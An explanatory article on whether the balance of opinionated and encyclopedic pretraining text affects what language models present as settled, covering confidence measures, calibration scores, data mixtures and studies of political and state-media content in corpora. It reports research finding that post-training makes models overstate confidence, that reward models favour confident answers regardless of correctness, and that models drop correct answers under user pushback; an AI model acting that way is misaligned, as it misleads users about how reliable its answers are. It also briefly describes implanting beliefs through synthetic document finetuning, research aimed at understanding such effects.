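# Does pretraining on opinionated text shape what language models treat as settled fact?

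## What it means for a language model to treat a claim as settled

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. For any passage, it computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the passage and repeats the calculation. The probabilities come from training on an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. Researchers call this first stage pretraining, and the text the pretraining corpus.

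Pretraining does not mark any sentence as true. The model learns to predict lines from chemistry textbooks and lines from arguments about referees in the same way, and the corpus contains plenty of both. Yet people now consult these models much as they once consulted reference books, and an unhedged answer suggests to them that the matter is settled. To test whether the balance between argument and encyclopedic statement in the corpus affects what a model presents as settled, a researcher has to know what the corpus contains and measure how sure the model is, both of which are harder than they sound.

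### What goes into a model

Developers decide how much of each kind of text to use, and those shares make up the data mixture. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, define it formally. They split the corpus into $n$ domains, often by source, and give domain $i$ a weight $k_i \ge 0$, with all the weights adding up to 1. The weight is the probability that the next piece of training text comes from that domain, so the model trains on the blend

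$$P_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i P_i$$

where $P_i$ is the distribution of text inside domain $i$. One common rule of thumb in their survey is to sample encyclopedic sources such as Wikipedia more heavily, because developers regard them as high quality.

Even so, the encyclopedia can be a tiny share of the pretraining data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full recipe for its Olmo models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists a pretraining mixture of 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages supply 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6% and computer code 6.89%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04%, about the same as their share of the raw pool, so the rule of thumb does not appear to have been applied here.

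Such a list doesn't show how much of the text is argument. An editorial, a product manual and a school's page on photosynthesis all count as web pages, and Ettinger and colleagues sorted theirs by topic and quality but not by format, though classifiers for format exist. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that politically engaged documents make up 5.4% of pretraining datasets on average. Arguments about films, phones and diets would add to that share.

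Researchers test the effect of one part of the training data with an ablation, in which they train matched models that differ only in that part. To judge a candidate dataset, the Olmo team typically continued training one model on 5 billion tokens of it plus 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared the result with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. To study the mixture as a whole, they trained a swarm of tiny models, each with 30 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and its own weighting of the data sources. Full-size models have billions of parameters and cost too much to train dozens of times. As Chen and colleagues point out, a small model only approximates what the large one would do, and the same caution applies to most of the evidence on opinion and certainty.

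Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may answer or may just as well add more questions in the same style. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For Olmo 3 this meant training on example responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses, then reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good output. The stages are not cleanly separated. Between pretraining and post-training, the Olmo team trained the model on a further 100 billion tokens of selected data, 5.9% of it synthetic question-and-answer text derived from Reddit. Material from forum discussions therefore reached the model a second time, rewritten as questions and answers.

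### One claim, two manners

Opinionated text, such as editorials, forum debates and comment threads, argues for a view or expresses a personal one. Encyclopedic text states information in a neutral voice, as reference articles and textbooks do. The same correct claim can appear in either. A reference article might say, "Human emissions of greenhouse gases are the main cause of global warming since the mid-twentieth century." A commenter might write, "Of course we caused global warming. We burned the coal and the oil, and I'm sick of people who deny it."

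Genre in this sense is easy to confuse with a document's topic, with its truth, and with whether it gives one side of a question or several. All four can vary separately:

| Document | Genre | Topic | Truth | Sides given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook line on the boiling point of water | Encyclopedic | Physics | True | One |
| Editorial that blames fossil fuels for warming | Opinionated | Climate | True | One |
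| Hoax reference article on a battle that never happened | Encyclopedic | History | False | One |
| Reference article on rival theories of the Bronze Age collapse | Encyclopedic | History | True as a report | Several |
| Forum thread for and against abortion | Opinionated | Ethics | No agreed answer | Several |

Real reference works vary more than the table shows. Wikipedia requires a neutral point of view, but articles with few or like-minded editors are more likely to reflect those editors' slant.

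Suppose a researcher replaces the comment threads in a corpus with reference articles and finds that the new model gives firmer answers about vaccines. The cause could be the calmer tone, the larger amount of medical text, the smaller number of falsehoods, or the absence of one side of the debate. An ablation that swaps whole sources can change all of these at once, so the researcher can learn little from it about the effect of opinion itself without holding the other properties constant.

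### Settled and contested questions

A question is settled when qualified people broadly agree on the answer, however much the public argues about it. It is contested when qualified people disagree about the facts, or when the dispute is one of values. Expert agreement and public argument are separate things, which gives four combinations:

| | Little public argument | Much public argument |
|---|---|---|
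| **Experts broadly agree** | The boiling point of water | Human causes of warming |
| **Experts disagree** | The cause of the Bronze Age collapse | The morality of abortion |

Whether informed people agree on a question is separate from how much the public argues about it. Water boils at about 100 °C at sea-level pressure, and almost nobody argues about this publicly. Climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, but the public argument continues. Archaeologists still dispute how much drought, earthquakes, invasion and the failure of trade contributed to the collapse of the eastern Mediterranean palace societies around 1200 BCE, mostly out of public view. On abortion, thoughtful people who accept the same biology reach opposite moral conclusions and argue about them publicly.

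People can argue about a claim at length in text even when experts agree on it. A training corpus shows the argument (the columns of this table) far more plainly than the expert agreement (the rows), because the argument appears directly in the documents. To learn whether experts agree, a model would have to distinguish which documents come from people who know the subject.

A model whose confidence simply fell as disagreement in its corpus rose would be firm about water and hesitant about abortion, so a quick test on those two topics would make it look sensible. But it would be far too hesitant about global warming, and it might be too firm about the Bronze Age if a handful of popular accounts each present one version of events as certain and few commenters object. Distinguishing a model that follows expert agreement from one that follows the amount of disagreement in its corpus therefore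 requires cases like warming and the Bronze Age, where the two differ.

Some question sets already include difficult cases. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, compiled 104 items that range from verifiable facts to matters of taste. The items include 24 factual questions from academic disciplines, 20 normative policy claims and 15 empirical claims that look settled but are in dispute.

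### Five measures of sureness

Two models may both answer that humans are warming the planet, one with 99% confidence and the other with 60%. They take the same stance but differ in confidence, and whether either level of confidence is warranted is a separate question. Most studies of training data look only at stance. Researchers who study confidence have at least five ways to measure it.

The most direct measure is the probability that the model assigns to its answer. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) used multiple-choice questions, took the probability of each option letter as the next token, and rescaled the four probabilities to add up to 1. If the letters A to D get 0.40, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, with the rest going to irrelevant tokens, the rescaled confidence in A is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. The method is much less useful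 for free-form answers, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways and the probability is split among them. Terranova and colleagues concluded that the figure then reflects the fluency of the text more than confidence in the answer.

A second approach is to ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the model gives the same answer. If eight of ten samples agree, confidence in that answer is 0.8. This needs no access to the model's internals, but a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 99 trivia questions to two commercial models and drew three extra answers to each. All three extra answers matched the original wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. One would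 expect this kind of repeated error when a misconception is common in the training data.

One can also ask the model to state its confidence in an answer as a percentage, although Terranova and colleagues noticed that models tend to give multiples of five. The number also depends on how the question is worded. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and rephrased the request for confidence, the stated confidence crossed a threshold of 80%, in either direction, for between 4% and 9% of answers.

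Most readers see hedging words, which researchers need a scale to convert into numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes one in its prompt, ranging from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) through "Likely" (0.6 to 0.7) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Readers interpret such words more loosely. English-speaking annotators in the study by Terranova and colleagues gave each expression a range about 0.23 wide on average.

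A model might still use "perhaps" consistently, but with a meaning of its own. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each hedge, they averaged the sampling agreement behind every sentence that contained it. The averages shifted across tasks. The order of the hedges, from least to most sure, looked steadier, but much of that came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation across tasks for one model, Qwen3-32B, dropped from 0.88 to 0.27.

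Some audits of current models count unhedged claims, because a missing hedge can also indicate that a model treats a claim as settled. When Liu and Ren asked a neutral "what is your take?", most models used almost no phrases like "I think", yet between a quarter and a half of the sentences that two judge models could classify expressed a position.

The last measure is resistance to challenge. *Certainty robustness* (2026) asks "Are you sure?" and records whether the model keeps its answer. However, a model may drop a correct answer because its confidence was low from the start or because post-training has made it defer to users. *Who Flips?* (2026) separates these causes by removing the social pressure. After a model answers correctly, it is given only a coherent argument for a wrong option. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates the act in the user's message (asking again, agreeing or objecting)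 from any answer the message contains. On short factual questions, messages containing the correct answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did. Saying only "I think that's wrong" made answers less stable but did not steer them toward any particular alternative.

The same model can therefore keep its answer under one challenge and change it under another. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that the models they tested were more confident in an answer once they had chosen it, but also gave too much weight to advice against it.

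### When the measures disagree

These measures often disagree. Across 23 small and medium-sized models, Terranova and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions, token probability best matched the rate of correct answers, followed by sampling agreement, hedging words, and the stated number. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a hard ten-option exam, the main models' stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than their token probabilities. On easier tasks, this gap mostly disappeared or reversed.

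Meyer and colleagues got a different ranking. For their two models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than sampling agreement did, but the result is fragile because each model made fewer than ten errors. The method of comparison may explain part of the conflict. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice of protocol can change which signal looks better even when the answers are identical. It is therefore hard to interpret a finding that some corpus made a model "more confident" without knowing which measure changed.

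In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether all these signals reflect one underlying degree of belief, with varying amounts of noise. They gave models sixteen questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney-disease screening, a party game with hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. The models had to give a probability for some questions and make a decision or a bet for others. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number between 0 and 1 from some of the replies and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time (50% is chance). The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

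Tran, by contrast, found that in conversations with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, while the probability of the answer text often rose on the same turns. Tran argues that signals that react to different things cannot all be estimates of one quantity. Both findings can be right, since the earlier one concerns strong models answering isolated questions and Tran's concerns a small model under pushback. The strong-model result is more relevant to assistants now in use, but most ablations of training data use small models, for which a single measure is least reliable.

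"Belief" here means only such patterns in behaviour. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, warn that it is hard to establish what a current model internally believes, and that the question may have no determinate answer. Answering the question about training data does not require resolving what a model internally believes.

### Scoring confidence against the truth

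Calibration is the match between confidence and the rate of being right. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence and, for each bin $b$ with $n_b$ answers, compares the share of right answers, $\text{acc}(b)$, with the average confidence, $\text{conf}(b)$:

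$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \right|$$

The Brier score skips the bins. It takes each answer's confidence $c_i$, compares it with the outcome $y_i$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and averages the squared differences:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Take ten invented answers, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%:

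| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Squared differences, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. The Brier score is (1.65 + 1.20)/10 = 0.285. Two confident mistakes account for more than half of the Brier score, because squaring gives large errors much more weight.

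ECE and the Brier score can rank models differently. A second model that gave 60% confidence to all ten answers and got six right would have a perfect ECE of 0, even though its confidence would not show which six were right. A third model that gave 90% to its six right answers and 10% to its four wrong ones would have a worse ECE, 0.10, but a better Brier score, 0.01 against the second model's 0.24. The third model would be more useful because its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A study that reports only ECE can therefore miss a change in training data that improves this separation. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because the formula uses the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

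Both scores depend on a good answer key. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that the automatic marking had counted as an error and threw out one disputed question. One model's accuracy then rose from 86% to 91%. Before these corrections, correct answers given with high confidence but marked wrong had looked like overconfidence.

### Questions without an answer key

Both formulas require $y_i$, the correct answer. A researcher can supply it for the water and warming examples. The Bronze Age collapse had causes, so a correct answer exists, but nobody can supply it yet. There is no answer key for the morality of abortion that the disputing parties would all accept.

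Treating the majority's answer as the correct one makes calibration scores misleading when people disagree. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using pairs of sentences for which 100 people had voted on whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. They imagined an oracle that reproduces the votes exactly, so if 60 people chose a label, it assigns that label a probability of 0.60. Scored against the majority label, the oracle is always right, but its confidence is well below 100%. Its expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier. To improve its score, the oracle would have to express more certainty than the people had.

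Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's distribution over answers with people's. If a model assigns 0.9 and 0.1 to two answers, and people split 0.6 to 0.4, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 0.3. For a question about the Bronze Age, a poll of archaeologists could provide the human distribution, and the comparison would show whether a model is surer than the field. For abortion, the comparison shows how closely a model matches whichever population the researcher chooses. A model that put 55% on "abortion is wrong" because 55% of respondents said so would match the survey, but the match would not make it correct about abortion.

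The question of who holds which view does have a correct answer. Liu and Ren ask about every item twice, once for what experts generally hold and once for the model's own position. If a suitable survey exists, a researcher can mark answers to the first version right or wrong and compute a Brier score over many of them. Answers to the second version give a stance and a degree of confidence, but there is no answer key for marking them.

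## Three views of what the training text does

Measuring which answer a model gives and how sure it is doesn't explain where the sureness came from. Work on training data suggests three possible sources: the kinds of writing in the corpus, the extent to which its documents agree, and the training that follows pretraining. Each source can be developed into a full view of what the training text does. These three views are reconstructed from claims in published papers. They are not named schools, and a researcher whose paper supplies one premise need not accept the conclusion.

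### The mixture sets the confidence

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model learns the distribution of language in its corpus during pretraining, and may replicate the factual errors it was trained on. If a model picks up these errors, it should also pick up how people phrase their claims, including how often they write "is", "I think" or "obviously".

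Genres differ in how they express certainty. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) found that in a popular pretraining dataset, expressions of uncertainty were associated with answers on question-and-answer sites, and expressions of certainty with questions. For example, someone asking for help might write, "I'm sure I followed the instructions." The paper suggests that models may be mimicking this usage rather than expressing their own uncertainty. More argument in a corpus could therefore make a model blunter or more hesitant, depending on whether the argument comes from editorials or from answers on question-and-answer sites.

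The effect of the shares follows from the formula for a data mixture. Given a prompt $x$, a perfect imitator of the corpus would continue with $y$ with probability

$$P_k(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, P_i(y \mid x), \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{k_i P_i(x)}{\sum_j k_j P_j(x)}$$

where $w_i(x)$ is the probability that a passage beginning with $x$ comes from domain $i$. Suppose, to invent some figures, that reference articles state a claim without a hedge 90% of the time and forum threads 40% of the time. If the prompt is equally common in both, and threads make up a quarter of the corpus, the imitator omits the hedge in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 77.5% of cases. Doubling the threads to half of the corpus lowers that to 65%.

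By the same formula, the effect is smaller when the prompt already indicates the genre. If the prompt is nine times as common in reference articles as in threads, the two figures become 88% and 85%. The mixture should matter most for prompts that could come from any genre, such as a bare question.

The weak step in this view is the inference from wording to confidence, because a model could copy a forum's hedges and still give the claim itself the same probability as before. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, warn that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. In one model, OLMo2-13B, training examples that merely talked about confidence often influenced the model's stated confidence more than examples related to the question did, though a smaller model in the same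 family tended to show the opposite. A stronger version of the view holds that training text also shapes the probabilities. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, compared these probabilities across nine data mixtures and treat calibration as something the choice of pretraining data can improve or damage.

### Agreement between documents decides

Pretraining rewards whatever helps a model predict the rest of the corpus. A fact that many documents presuppose therefore helps more than a claim that appears in one document and conflicts with all the others. For example, a model that has learned that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw will predict biographies, quiz answers and travel guides a little better.

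The same reasoning applies to sources. Knowing the content of a Wikipedia article probably helps more in predicting other text than knowing a post on 4chan, an anonymous message board. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives this example. It reports that models learned which source tags marked statements consistent with other data, and then absorbed new statements with those tags more readily. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proposes that style works in the same way. Under its "Consistency-Driven Feature Preference Hypothesis", a model detects features that indicate how well a text agrees with other data, and uses them to select what to learn. A newspaper's tone would then influence the model only because text in that tone has tended to agree with the other data.

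If so, a model should be able to absorb a claim even when its source does not look authoritative. Researchers implant beliefs in models through *synthetic document finetuning*, which is further training on generated documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that directly reinforcing the claim and keeping the documents consistent with one another mattered more than making them realistic, and that the apparent credibility of the sources was secondary.

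Suppose ten documents date a battle, and five say 1204 while the other five each give a different year. A model that matched these frequencies would give 1204 a probability of 0.5 and each other year 0.1. If the other five all said 1207, the two years would tie. Counting alone can explain this effect of agreement. The more controversial claim is that a model gives scattered errors less total probability than their share of the documents, so that 1204 gets more than 0.5, but gives errors that follow one consistent rule their full share.

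This argument does not require the consistent documents to be true. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on contradictory mathematics and concluded that they fail to filter out "consistent or learnable false structure", not falsehood in general. Compression might explain this, since a single false rule takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated mistakes, but Krestnikov offers that idea as motivation and does not claim to have measured it.

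The experiments in these papers mostly used arithmetic, made-up biographies and generated documents. Their results seem to imply that a coherent body of opinion would teach a model a claim as effectively as a coherent encyclopedia would. That conclusion goes beyond what the papers show, because real opinion is seldom as orderly as a false rule of arithmetic.

### Later training decides

The third view grants that the corpus shapes the confidence of a base model, and denies that this is the confidence users meet.

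The pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to whatever came next, so poorly calibrated confidence raises it. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to answers that the text supports only 60% of the time. Its average loss on whether the answer holds is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering the confidence to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining should correct miscalibration that is this easy to fix, and finds that base models are well calibrated even over the meaning of whole answers. However, the loss measures confidence against the text, so if 60% of the relevant passages repeat a myth, the loss is lowest when the model has 60% confidence in the myth.

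Post-training optimises for other goals. Kalai and colleagues point out that most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so a model optimised for such tests should always guess. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a mistake lost nine points, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 × 9 = −8 points, and answering would score better than "I don't know" on average only above 90% confidence. The penalty would change how readily the model answers without changing what it knows.

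Human preferences may have the same effect as the benchmarks. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier work in which reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, tended to favour confident responses whether or not they were correct. It also compares six base models with their post-trained versions and identifies post-training as the main source of miscalibration. The chat template, the formatting that divides a conversation into turns, adds to it. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) likewise reports that base models rarely make factual errors with high confidence and that post-training multiplies such errors.

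At its strongest, the view implies that assistants pretrained on corpora with very different shares of argument would sound equally sure after the same post-training. The papers on miscalibration show that post-training has a large effect, but they don't rule out a large effect from the corpus as well.

### What each view predicts

Three tests would help to separate the views:

| Test | Mixture | Agreement | Later training |
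|---|---|---|---|
| Double the share of argument while the claims stay fixed | Answers shift towards the way argument asserts things, whether blunter or more hedged | Little change, because the documents agree as much as before | The base model may change, but the assistant sounds about as sure as before |
| Add a minority of false documents that agree with one another | The false claim gains according to how many documents state it and how firmly; their coherence adds nothing | The false claim keeps its full share, where the same number of unrelated errors would lose ground | The base model gives the claim roughly its share of the text; post-training settles whether users hear it, and how firmly |
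| Compare a base model with its assistant version | Base models from blunter corpora become blunter assistants | Both versions favour the same claims; no prediction about overall sureness | The assistant is surer than its accuracy warrants, whatever the corpus |

A researcher who doubled the share of argumentative text by swapping whole sources would change the claims along with the genre. To change only the genre, the researcher would have to write the same claims in both genres and keep each claim's share of the text constant.

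The documents in the false minority agree with one another but conflict with everything else, which is a particular problem for the agreement view. If they share a recognisable style or source, Li and colleagues' hypothesis implies that a model would learn to discount them. Without such a marker, they should keep their share of influence. A fair test would therefore include both kinds of false document and a control group of unrelated errors.

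Comparing one base model with one assistant can show that post-training raised confidence, but not whether the corpus still matters afterwards. Testing that requires several base models trained on different data mixtures and then given the same post-training. Fan and colleagues built such a set at two model sizes, and the differences in confidence between mixtures persisted more strongly after post-training in the smaller models than in the larger ones. This makes it harder to apply small-scale results about mixtures to assistants in use.

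### Where the views are compatible

Much of the apparent conflict between the three views disappears if they describe different kinds of sureness, in which case they could all be right. The training mixture could set the wording, agreement between documents could set which claim gets the higher probability, and post-training could set the number an assistant gives when a user asks how sure it is.

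The mixture and agreement views also overlap because genre and agreement tend to occur together in real text. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that models group authors by shared features, such as formality and consistency with certain facts, and so form a truthful "persona" that they can apply to new topics. They contrast this with the classic picture, in which a model repeats the most frequent statement. If formal writers usually agree with one another, a model that favours formal text and a model that favours agreement will behave alike on most web text. The preference for formal text that Li and colleagues report therefore fits both views, and distinguishing them would require varying formality and agreement separately.

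Post-training does not necessarily erase what a model learned in pretraining, either. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pattern of internal activity in base models that tracks confidence, and reports that the same pattern can still raise or lower the confidence that the instruction-tuned versions state. So an assistant could keep a usable confidence signal from pretraining and still overstate its confidence to users.

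### Where they part

The simplest case is a corpus that gives only one side of a dispute. On all three views, such a corpus could change which side a base model takes, but the views differ on whether it would make the model surer. On the agreement view it should, because removing one side also removes the contradictions. On the mixture view, the effect depends on how the remaining side writes. If later training decides what the model treats as settled, an assistant might not change in either its position or how sure it is.

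When the training text contains both sides of a contradiction, the dispute is over what leads a model to favor one version. It could be the number of documents supporting that version and how forcefully they state it, or how consistent those documents are with one another. A related question is whether tone, named sources and hedging still have an effect once a researcher has removed their correlation with agreement among documents. The mixture view requires that they do, while the agreement view predicts that they don't.

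The text also differs from the truth on settled questions that people still argue about, such as whether humans are warming the planet. On the agreement view, a model might not be too hesitant about these questions, because the scientific documents support one another, while people who reject the conclusion variously blame the sun, natural cycles or faulty thermometers, and these explanations don't fit together well. Whether base models benefit from this needs to be tested. Good calibration on trivia questions is little evidence either way, because text and truth mostly coincide there.

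The views also have different implications for developers. If the training mixture sets a model's confidence, replacing argument with carefully chosen factual text should change calibration directly. If confidence depends on how much the texts agree, curation helps only so far as it removes contradictions, and it could do harm by leaving a single coherent error with nothing to contradict it. If later training sets confidence, better pretraining text mostly adds knowledge.

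Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that the effects of pretraining text about AI systems were weaker after post-training but still present. The strongest form of the later-training view therefore fails for behaviour, but it could still hold for confidence, which their experiments did not measure.

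## Does one-sided text change the side a model takes?

Experiments since 2023 have shown that adding one-sided text to a model's training usually moves its answers towards that side. They show less clearly whether the model also becomes more confident, because most of them score answers on a scale that combines the direction of a view with its strength.

### Early experiments

For *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues further trained copies of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of similar size. Three corpora came from news sites and three from the forum site Reddit, with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning corpus in each set. They then tested the copies on the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a questionnaire that gives a social score and an economic score, each ranging from −10 (liberal or left-wing)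 to 10 (conservative or right-wing).

Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models toward that side. RoBERTa's social score fell from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit forums. Most of the other shifts were small, though, and training for longer on more partisan text did not push the scores to the extremes.

Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, against 0.64 for news, but news moved the economic score more, by 0.90 points against 0.61 for Reddit. Feng and colleagues suspect that subject matter explains both results, because political argument on social media concentrates on social issues while the news covers more economics. Forum posts also argue more openly than news reports do, but that alone would not explain why news had the larger effect on the economic score.

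In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) used opinion surveys instead of a political scale. They adapted BERT to a week of coronavirus coverage from a single outlet (CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or NPR), about 384 articles on average. The adapted model filled a gap in a sentence based on a survey question, such as whether the outbreak was a "major" or a "minor" threat to Americans' health. Its score for "minor" was the probability it gave to that word and its synonyms, divided by the probability that unadapted BERT gave to the word.

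These scores correlated at 0.458 with the share of each outlet's audience who chose the answer, compared with 0.274 for BERT without the news. For a separate set of questions about consumer confidence, the correlation was only 0.104.

A probability partly reflects a model's confidence. However, Chu and colleagues compared it with how many people held an opinion, not with whether the opinion was right, so a model that closely matched a badly informed audience would have counted as a success.

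### Counting the sides in open corpora

Both of those teams chose the text they added. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues studied what large corpora already contain. They sampled the training data of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used two language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

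The pretraining data had 1.66 to 2.55 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. In two of Olmo 3's post-training datasets, the ratios were 4.46 and 6.28. An earlier version of the paper gave a range of 3 to 12, which suggests that such counts are unstable. On news articles that people had labelled, the classifiers correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

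The researchers then compared the documents with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. They scored the documents on each issue by subtracting the number against from the number in favour and dividing by the total of the two. For the models, they collected 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, using 72 wordings of each statement. The correlation between the documents' scores and the models' averaged 0.88 across seven pairings of a model with a dataset it had trained on (0.90 in the earlier version).

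Even a correlation that high is weak evidence when it rests on eight points. The usual way to find the margin of error for a correlation $r$ over $n$ points is to convert it to a quantity $z$ whose standard error depends only on $n$:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For Falcon 2, with $r = 0.88$ and $n = 8$, $z$ is 1.376 and the standard error is 0.447. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval for $z$ from 0.499 to 2.252, which converts back to correlations between 0.46 and 0.98, the same interval the paper gives. Pythia's correlation was 0.66, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.93, so its results are compatible with no relation. The formula also treats the eight issues as independent, but they aren't, since support for social welfare tends to go with support for environmental protection.

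A bigger difficulty is how alike the corpora are. The stances in the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. Suppose a model's answers correlate at 0.88 with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another one. The lowest correlation that the model's answers could then have with the other corpus is

$$0.88 \times 0.96 - \sqrt{(1-0.88^2)(1-0.96^2)} \approx 0.71$$

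We would expect the high average if models learn their politics from their training text, but it doesn't show whether a particular corpus influenced a model or whether most English web text shares the same leaning. If the leaning is shared, a model would seem to follow even a corpus it wasn't trained on. Ceron and colleagues describe the relation as an association and don't claim it is causal.

Ceron and colleagues cite two narrower studies of particular topics. One, by You and colleagues (2026), used keywords to find political content in C4, a large corpus of cleaned web pages. The other, by Xu and colleagues (2025), collected training documents about 32 US Supreme Court cases and found a strong correlation between the documents' stances and the models'. A keyword search can show that a corpus discusses a topic, but not which side each document takes or whether the model learned its stance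 from those documents.

### State media in Chinese training data

Showing causation rather than correlation requires one-sided text that is easy to recognise, evidence that models train on it, and an experiment that adds more of it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides all three for China. China's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print. The team used 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts, and 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches officially approved political content. They call the combined collection state-coordinated media.

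In their first study, they searched for this material in CulturaX, an open training dataset made from web pages. They scored each of its 189 million Chinese documents by how many five-word sequences it shared with the state articles, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and counted scores of 0.2 or higher as matches. Research assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3 and judged that in at least 86% of them, one text had copied the other or both had copied a common source.

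About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. The rate was between 3.28% and 23.98% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, while documents about football or the weather stayed close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most of the official wording reached the dataset through other websites.

Waight and colleagues write that the 1.64% of documents matching state-coordinated media is about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The comparison is uneven because it counts state-coordinated media by matching passages but Wikipedia by web address. When they searched for Wikipedia passages in the same way, 0.13% of CulturaX matched, which makes state-coordinated media about 12 times as common. The ratio of 41 does hold if both sides are counted by web address, since Chinese government and court sites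 supply 1.65% of the documents and Wikipedia 0.04%. By either count, training on this dataset exposes a model to far more official language than encyclopedia text.

Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so in the second study the team looked for traces of it in what their models write. They picked out the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from the rest of CulturaX, and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each. They counted a phrase as memorised if the model's ending differed from the original by less than 40% of its characters. The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from elsewhere on the Chinese web.

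That test used models from 2024 or earlier. Messing, a co-author of the paper, has since repeated it with newer models and reports substantially higher rates.

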